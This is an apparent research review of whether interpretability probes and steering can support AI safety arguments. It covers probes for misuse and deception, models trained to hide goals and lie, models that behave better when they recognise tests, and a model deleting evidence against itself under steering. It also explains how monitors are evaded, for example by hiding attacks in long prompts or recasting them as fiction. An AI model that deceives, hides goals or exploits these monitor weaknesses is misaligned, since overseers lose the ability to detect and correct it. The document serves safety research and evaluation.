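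Reading supposedly more meaningful features doesn't make probes reliable on data unlike their training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on eight such datasets, which, for instance, changed the language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built on sparse autoencoder latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations.

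The length of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes in the table only on short prompts, then hid some of these requests in very long prompts full of code.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
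|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest scores of single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The failure in the first row comes from averaging scores over the whole prompt. Suppose an attack has 500 tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts that average above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.997, so the probe misses the same attack. Using the highest-scoring window instead keeps the attack detectable, but using the highest-scoring single tokens gives harmless text too many chances to be flagged.

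The windowed probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of a story, so its success on one kind of shift didn't show that it would handle another.

### Results from live traffic

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

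The system ran for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the result. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. False alarms therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Calculating the detection rate would also require knowing how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

Evidence about missed attacks comes from people paid to find them. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to most of the target questions. This is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts, but it covers misuse by users, which is easier to label than deception by the model because people can often recognise it by reading the exchange.

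### Changes in users and training

The second premise can also contain an unnoticed claim about an intervention. Opening a model to new users changes its inputs, and training it further changes its weights, both of which are upstream of the probe. A developer who assumes that an old monitor will still work after either change is predicting the effect of an intervention, even if nobody plans to edit an activation.

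When the model is unchanged but its users are new, the developer can reweight the detection rates for tested kinds of attack by how common each kind is among the new users, as in the transport formula. If 30% of attacks came in long prompts, the plain-average probe, which misses 99.1% of those attacks and 13.7% of the others, would miss about 39% overall (0.7 × 13.7% + 0.3 × 99.1%).

Further training can change a probe's scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with later public versions without changing the probes or their thresholds. In 8 of 9 comparisons, mostly between a base model and its chat version, the false-alarm rate at least doubled. Another nine comparisons mostly involved updates to models already trained to follow instructions.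 The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The two groups of comparisons also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison. Shifting every score by the same amount can produce this pattern. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. Adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score, harmful and harmless, raises that rate to 15% but doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

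Users are less likely to notice missed detections than false alarms. After one update to a Mistral model, the monitor's false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, and its detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. A developer who watched only for complaints about false alarms might have thought the monitor had improved.

Shire and Kim could restore the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons in the first group by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This needs no new labels, but measuring the detection rate again also requires labelled harmful prompts.

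Resetting a threshold can't restore a broken link between a signal and a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning, for example, broke the link between harmfulness and refusal. Training or selecting models by a probe's output can also break the link, because this may favour low scores even if the bad behaviour remains.

Knowing the mechanism can therefore support the second premise, although the monitoring argument doesn't require this knowledge. If a model can't deceive anyone without the computation a probe reads, training that preserves the deception must preserve that computation in some form. But if the probe reads only a by-product of the deception, training could remove the by-product without changing the behaviour.

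### The argument from silence

After an alarm, someone can read the transcript and look for other evidence. Without an alarm, usually no one checks, so a missed case can go unnoticed. The argument "no sign of deception inside, so no deception" therefore depends on the missed-detection rate, 1 − d.

Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that shows how much this rate can vary. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, it steered questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denied having this goal. It behaved normally for customers on the free tier. The researchers asked the model about the hidden goal in both settings and ran a probe on the denials.

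| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a hidden goal after silence, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 94% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Free tier | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. On the business tier, silence would be good evidence that the model has no hidden goal. On the free tier, an alarm is equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden goal, so silence is not evidence either way. An auditor who tested only the free tier but relied on the business-tier detection rate would wrongly treat silence as good evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

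Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that on the free tier the model may, in a sense, believe its denial. If so, the probe's result that the model isn't lying would be correct. But the same model would still promote the company to business customers, so finding no lie in one conversation doesn't show that the model has no hidden goal.

A missed-detection rate supports the argument from silence only if researchers measure it on the kind of deception the argument rules out, in settings where the model might deceive. Cooney and colleagues also require that the tests be at least as demanding as the real model's training and deployment, and that the model not make its lies easier to detect when it recognises a test. Researchers could steer the model against recognising tests, but they would need to know what that edit does.

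To show with 95% confidence that a probe misses fewer than 1% of cases, researchers would need to test it on 299 independent examples and have it catch them all. These have to be real examples of the relevant deception, and Cooney and colleagues say researchers have none from highly capable models with harmful goals of their own.

### Why instructed lies may not count

Researchers often create examples by telling a model to lie. Smith and colleagues give three reasons why these may differ from strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something:

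- **Reflex.** A model may have learned to give a false answer in response to a cue, without considering what anyone will believe.
- **Roleplay.** A model may treat the instructions as fiction. Told to hide a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene with descriptions of its posture and expression.
- **Changed beliefs.** Instructions can alter what a model treats as true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was hard to make it drop the claim. Smith and colleagues think the claim may have been sincere.

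A probe could flag every lie a model is instructed to tell by detecting that the model is writing fiction or obeying a strange instruction. Such a probe could miss a model that lies for its own reasons.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether methods that detect prompted lies also work on models trained to lie. They trained 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, where guessing scores 0.5. For the type of probe used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. For a new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

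A follow-up test helps explain the two drops. It used an ordinary model with written instructions to hide its belief about the user's gender. The older type of probe still scored about 0.5, so it failed on this kind of lie even when the model had no special training. The newer probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

Even these examples may be too easy. Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed a belief that contradicted what it said, so that they could confirm it was lying. Researchers can label only the lies that some method already exposes, so the lies that are hardest to detect may never be tested. Smith and colleagues add that labeling by written reasoning would count deception as honest when the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

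*Telling FIBS* reports more encouraging results. Its probes, trained mostly on artificial examples, achieved AUROCs of 90.4% to 99.7% on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probes also detected false answers to politically sensitive questions by models developed in China, with AUROCs of at least 98% in all but the smallest model. Nobody had instructed those models to lie for the study. However, the test kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it doesn't show how many subtler falsehoods the probes would miss.

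Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that there is less than a 5% chance it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. They think a detector could plausibly have a more modest use as one of several auditing tools that help auditors decide what to investigate. An alarm from the detector can be useful for that purpose even if the absence of an alarm is not useful evidence.

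## Safety arguments that need to know what a change will do

A probe can usefully raise an alarm even if nobody knows what editing the activations would do. But developers also use a model's internals to argue that they can correct the model, test it in an altered state, retrain it safely or remove something dangerous from it. These arguments depend on what the change would do, yet the evidence for them often comes from the unedited model or from a different kind of edit.

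| Argument | Finding | Assumption about a change | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| If we can detect an error inside the model, we can correct it | A probe recognises cases that the model gets wrong | Editing the activations fixes these errors without causing others | Edit the model on new cases and count the errors fixed and caused |
| If we suppress a model's awareness of being tested, we see how it behaves in deployment | Some features are more active during tests | Suppressing them puts the model in the state it would have in real use | Make the edit in a model whose behaviour outside tests is known |
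| If a feature drives a bad trait, filtering data or training against the feature prevents the trait | The feature is stronger in models with the trait, and steering along it changes the trait | Training that keeps the feature weak also keeps the trait weak | Train with and without the filter or penalty, and with random controls |
| If dangerous knowledge is located in one place, removing it there makes the model safe | Probes or patches find the knowledge there | Nothing else can supply it, even after more training | Try to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning |

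### Correcting errors that a probe can detect

In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested the first argument on medical triage, deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 200 cases written by a doctor and 200 real messages about patients on Medicaid, an American public health insurance programme. Doctors judged that 144 of the 400 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, reported the hazard in 65 of those 144 (45%), while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

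Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, but subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC isn't meaningful because they measure different things. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy, which was 96.25%, or 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%.

They then tried to make the models detect hazards they had missed. In Qwen, they shifted activations along the average difference between those for hazards the model had reported and those for hazards it had missed. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the values of the 20 latents most associated with hazards. A second model, Steerling-8B, has a built-in layer of 33,732 concepts whose values researchers can set by hand. The Steerling results cover only the doctor-written cases.

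| Edit | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: push along the difference, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: same push, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
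| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The strong push in Qwen was the only edit in the table that fixed more cases than it broke, and it still left 76% of the misses uncorrected. Concept steering did no better than random changes. Its best setting among the fixed values switched hazard concepts off, although the goal was to make the model report more hazards. The few corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general.

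The result for the sparse autoencoder is much weaker evidence. Basu and colleagues trained it on activations from only the 400 cases, and it was not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 latents active on each token. No reply changed, even when they doubled the strength of the edit or edited random latents. They suggest that later layers compensated. But the edit also replaced the layer's activation with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which should have changed at least a few replies. The edit may therefore never have taken effect.

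The best result may also be too optimistic. Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they didn't run the random control at strength 10. A program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program counted 105 detections in the unedited model's replies, so about 40 of the 79 misses may have been detections in different words. An edit that changed only the wording could therefore count as a correction. The comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, where a push towards reporting hazards could cause false alarms.

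It isn't clear that the model represented the hazards in the first place. Hazards appeared in 132 of the 200 doctor-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages, so a classifier that used only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did better than that, but it already scored 0.964 at the first layer, before most of the model's processing. Much of its success could therefore come from the wording of the cases.

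The study is good evidence that detecting an error doesn't automatically give you a way to correct it, which fits the earlier finding that detecting and steering can require different directions. It doesn't show that the errors can't be corrected. Orgad and colleagues say that targeted repairs based on a model's internals are not yet fully practical. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe to send cases to a person instead, for which it only needs to predict hazards correctly on new cases.

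### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers want to know how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, describes the steering experiment that the Google DeepMind team cited. Researchers put the model in invented situations that gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to some misbehaviour.

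The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted the vectors one at a time, at every token position.

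| Test | Unedited replies that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions without the edit | Misaligned actions with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 prompts, all 14 edits made the model mention tests less often. Ten random latents of the same size had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions, so strength alone doesn't explain the misbehaviour. The 9% figure is less certain, because the researchers tried many vectors and tuned the strength to produce large effects. Even for one vector chosen in advance, 8 misaligned actions in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of 4% to 15%.

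The random latents don't rule out that the edit made the model less careful. In one example, the edited model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for the unedited model when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or impaired its reasoning. A stronger control would use vectors unrelated to tests that make the model equally careless.

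The edited state may also differ from a genuine belief that the situation is real. The prompt still contains all the clues that made the model suspicious. A person who came to believe that a situation was real would also expect real consequences, but weakening a feature for fiction doesn't necessarily make the model expect them. One contrast pushed the model towards the idea that it was talking with a user, although the scenario contained automated messages and no user. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the vectors directly encode ethics, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule this out.

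Observing the unedited model gives some support to the belief interpretation. The researchers sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Four of the suspicion-related latents were slightly better than chance at predicting which of these replies were misaligned. Awareness of tests may therefore restrain the model in ordinary runs too, but these latents explain only a small part of the variation.

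The edit itself might reveal to the model that it is being tested. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering, and the best detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms on unedited runs. These models were specially trained to detect steering, so the result is not evidence that Claude noticed the edits. But developers can't assume that no model can detect steering.

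Results from one model may not apply to another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of steering test awareness on safety behaviour varied across open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies similar edits to six open models, so outside researchers can check the results. Anthropic has continued to use the method. Its assessment of Claude Mythos looked for unspoken awareness of tests and studied the effect of suppressing it, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

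A direct test needs a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. Hua describes work on models trained to act differently when they are being evaluated. If suppressing such a model's awareness of being evaluated brings out the behaviour it learned for deployment, the edit works at least in that case. Without this check, misbehaviour under steering is a reason to investigate, but good behaviour is only weak reassurance, because the edit may have missed the relevant part of the model's state. Anthropic concludes that its results point to a need for more realistic tests.

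### Training against a feature

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it malicious on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, kept the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered with each one. Ten had especially strong effects. Steering toward one of them, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

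This establishes what editing the activations does. The claim that developers could prevent the trait by holding the latent down during training is about changing the weights, and training might produce the same behaviour without relying on that latent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested that claim in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 20 latents that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. Then they fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with an extra penalty:

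total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a latent's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula is for latents that promote misalignment. For latents that counteract misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases in activity.

Without the penalty, 40% of replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty lowered this to 21%. A very strong one lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies were then incoherent. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the training data contained bad advice on other subjects or insecure code. Across six kinds of data, a penalty between these two strengths reduced misalignment by an average of 93%, while the models still learned most of the narrow bad behaviour they were trained on.

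The choice of latents mattered. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only because their activity had increased most, had little effect or only part of the effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in four open models, including the same Llama model. How much a latent's activity had changed didn't predict how well it steered the model, and only about 20% of the latents selected by meaning could cause misalignment. A change in activity helps narrow the search, but it is poor evidence of what an edit or penalty will do.

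The prediction held for one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the penalised one. When they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, so the signal was still passing through that layer in a form the 20 latents didn't cover. They searched again and found more latents there that could steer the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

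Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how much depends on the kind of change. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small subspace. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 27.7% of the time. The effect of removing the subspace varied:

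- Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%. Removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%.
- Removing it from the activations only after fine-tuning, while the model wrote its replies, cut misalignment by about a third.
- Removing it from the weight updates during fine-tuning had no effect (26.6%, against 26.7% without the edit).

The change that succeeded completely also removed what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The share of replies that followed the narrow bad-advice task fell from 90% to 0%. This measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so the two aren't independent. The experiments with weight updates also trained fewer parts of the network, and all the results come from one model. Even so, someone who knew only that the subspace could cause misalignment couldn't have predicted these three results.

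Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or hallucination. In preventative steering, developers add a trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should not build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi recommended the method in 2025 because it preserved general ability. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination to check what else the method changed.

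| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, without steering → with the strongest | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning had raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%, so the vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had weakened refusal and steering counteracted that. Here the side effect improved safety, but steering against sycophancy in Llama raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by a few points at most, so they would not have shown these effects. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes, however, appeared in all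 three models.

Developers also want to use these features to screen training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes flagging examples that would shift a model along a persona vector. This assumes that leaving out those examples would prevent the trait. Vetter and colleagues tested a related prediction, that adding texts which activate a misalignment feature would cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most, and many of the documents they found were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents strengthened 21 of 23 features, as expected.

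The human-written documents produced little of this behaviour. When the researchers turned them into replies to prompts, the misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and at that rate 32% of the model's replies were incoherent. When a language model wrote new prompts and replies based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% incoherent. In the same Gemma model, synthetic replies based on random documents produced a rate of only 4.0%. The content therefore mattered, but so did the format or the machine-written style, and a filter based only on feature activity would miss this. The researchers did not remove documents and retrain a model from scratch, so the study doesn't show whether filtering works.

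Steering also gave a poor indication of which layers matter in fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained only three layers at a time on unsafe advice. Unsafe behaviour spread to other topics most readily from the earliest layers and least readily from later ones. But when they steered a Qwen model, the middle layers had the strongest effect. They could predict the spread from behaviour alone, using

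Φ⁻¹(rate on a new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A line fitted to some models predicted the unsafe behaviour of models left out of the fit moderately well, with a median R² of 0.67. It did better for sycophancy, at 0.94. Developers who want to use a model's internals to forecast the result of fine-tuning should compare their forecasts with a simple behavioural rule like this one.

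One prediction did hold across training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining still steered the model after all later training. This is useful for someone who plans to steer the later model, but it doesn't show that blocking the vectors would have prevented the corresponding traits.

### Removing knowledge from where it seems to be located

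Unlearning methods try to make a trained model lose a capability, such as knowledge about making weapons. Knowing where the model stores that knowledge may not tell developers what to edit. Even for individual facts, causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, did not predict which layer was best to edit. For safety, the capability must also stay lost if an attacker trains the model further.

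A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose the middle layers of a network compute k(x), the answer to each dangerous question x, and a later layer passes it on with weight w:

output = w · k(x)

Setting w to 0 removes every answer, which appears to confirm the test that located the knowledge at w, but it leaves k(x) intact. If an attacker fine-tunes the model on one question and its answer, training will raise w, and the answers to all the other questions will return as well. If the edit had destroyed k(x), the attacker would have had to teach the model each answer again.

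According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), unlearning in real models resembles the first case because it suppresses behaviour without removing the capability. Earlier studies repeatedly recovered such capabilities with very little fine-tuning. Filtering the relevant material out of the training data is one of the few methods shown to resist such recovery, but someone has to recognise the material first. Models can pick up traits from data with no visible connection to them, and the paper found that methods for tracing a behaviour back to training examples couldn't reliably filter out such data.

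Nadaf tried to remove a disposition, rather than knowledge, in a similar way. One edit changed the weights so that they could no longer write to the persona subspace. To distinguish removal from suppression, Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the activations at increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, bringing it back should have taken a stronger push, but the edited model became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the space that the edit had supposedly cleared.

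Two other weight edits also failed, but all three relied on the subspace found by reading activations. The weight changes from fine-tuning were concentrated in different directions, and Nadaf didn't try removing those after training. The failures are therefore strong evidence against using activations to choose where to edit weights, but weaker evidence against weight editing in general.

For dangerous knowledge, the best test is to fine-tune the edited model on part of what it was supposed to forget and then ask about the rest. The right comparison is a model that never learned the material, fine-tuned in the same way. If the edited model recovers the untaught answers faster than that model, some of the knowledge was still there. A test that only asks questions after the edit can't show whether the knowledge remains, because setting w to 0 passes it perfectly even if it does.

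### Evidence from internals in risk reports

The Sonnet 4.5 system card uses its steering results to support two conclusions. The first is that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The second, more reassuring conclusion is that even under the most effective edits on the 100 prompts, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers edited only Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4 also recognised some of the tests, suppressing its awareness could have raised its rate too. And if the edit only partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness, its rate outside tests could be higher than the measured rate.

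Anthropic bases its overall judgement on many tests of behaviour as well as these edits. It states that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests wouldn't be enough to be confident about its behaviour in the real world. It also recommends examining models' internals as a standard part of safety testing before release, which is reasonable if the main purpose is to find problems that other tests missed.

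Outside reviewers can check the reasoning in such reports more easily than the experiments. In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. To find out whether a steering result depended on the choice of vector or strength, a reviewer would also need to run other edits on the model.

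METR's October 2026 review covered a later Anthropic report, which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require knowing what an edit to the activations would do, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Developers will then need better evidence that a model is aligned or that their changes to it work as intended.
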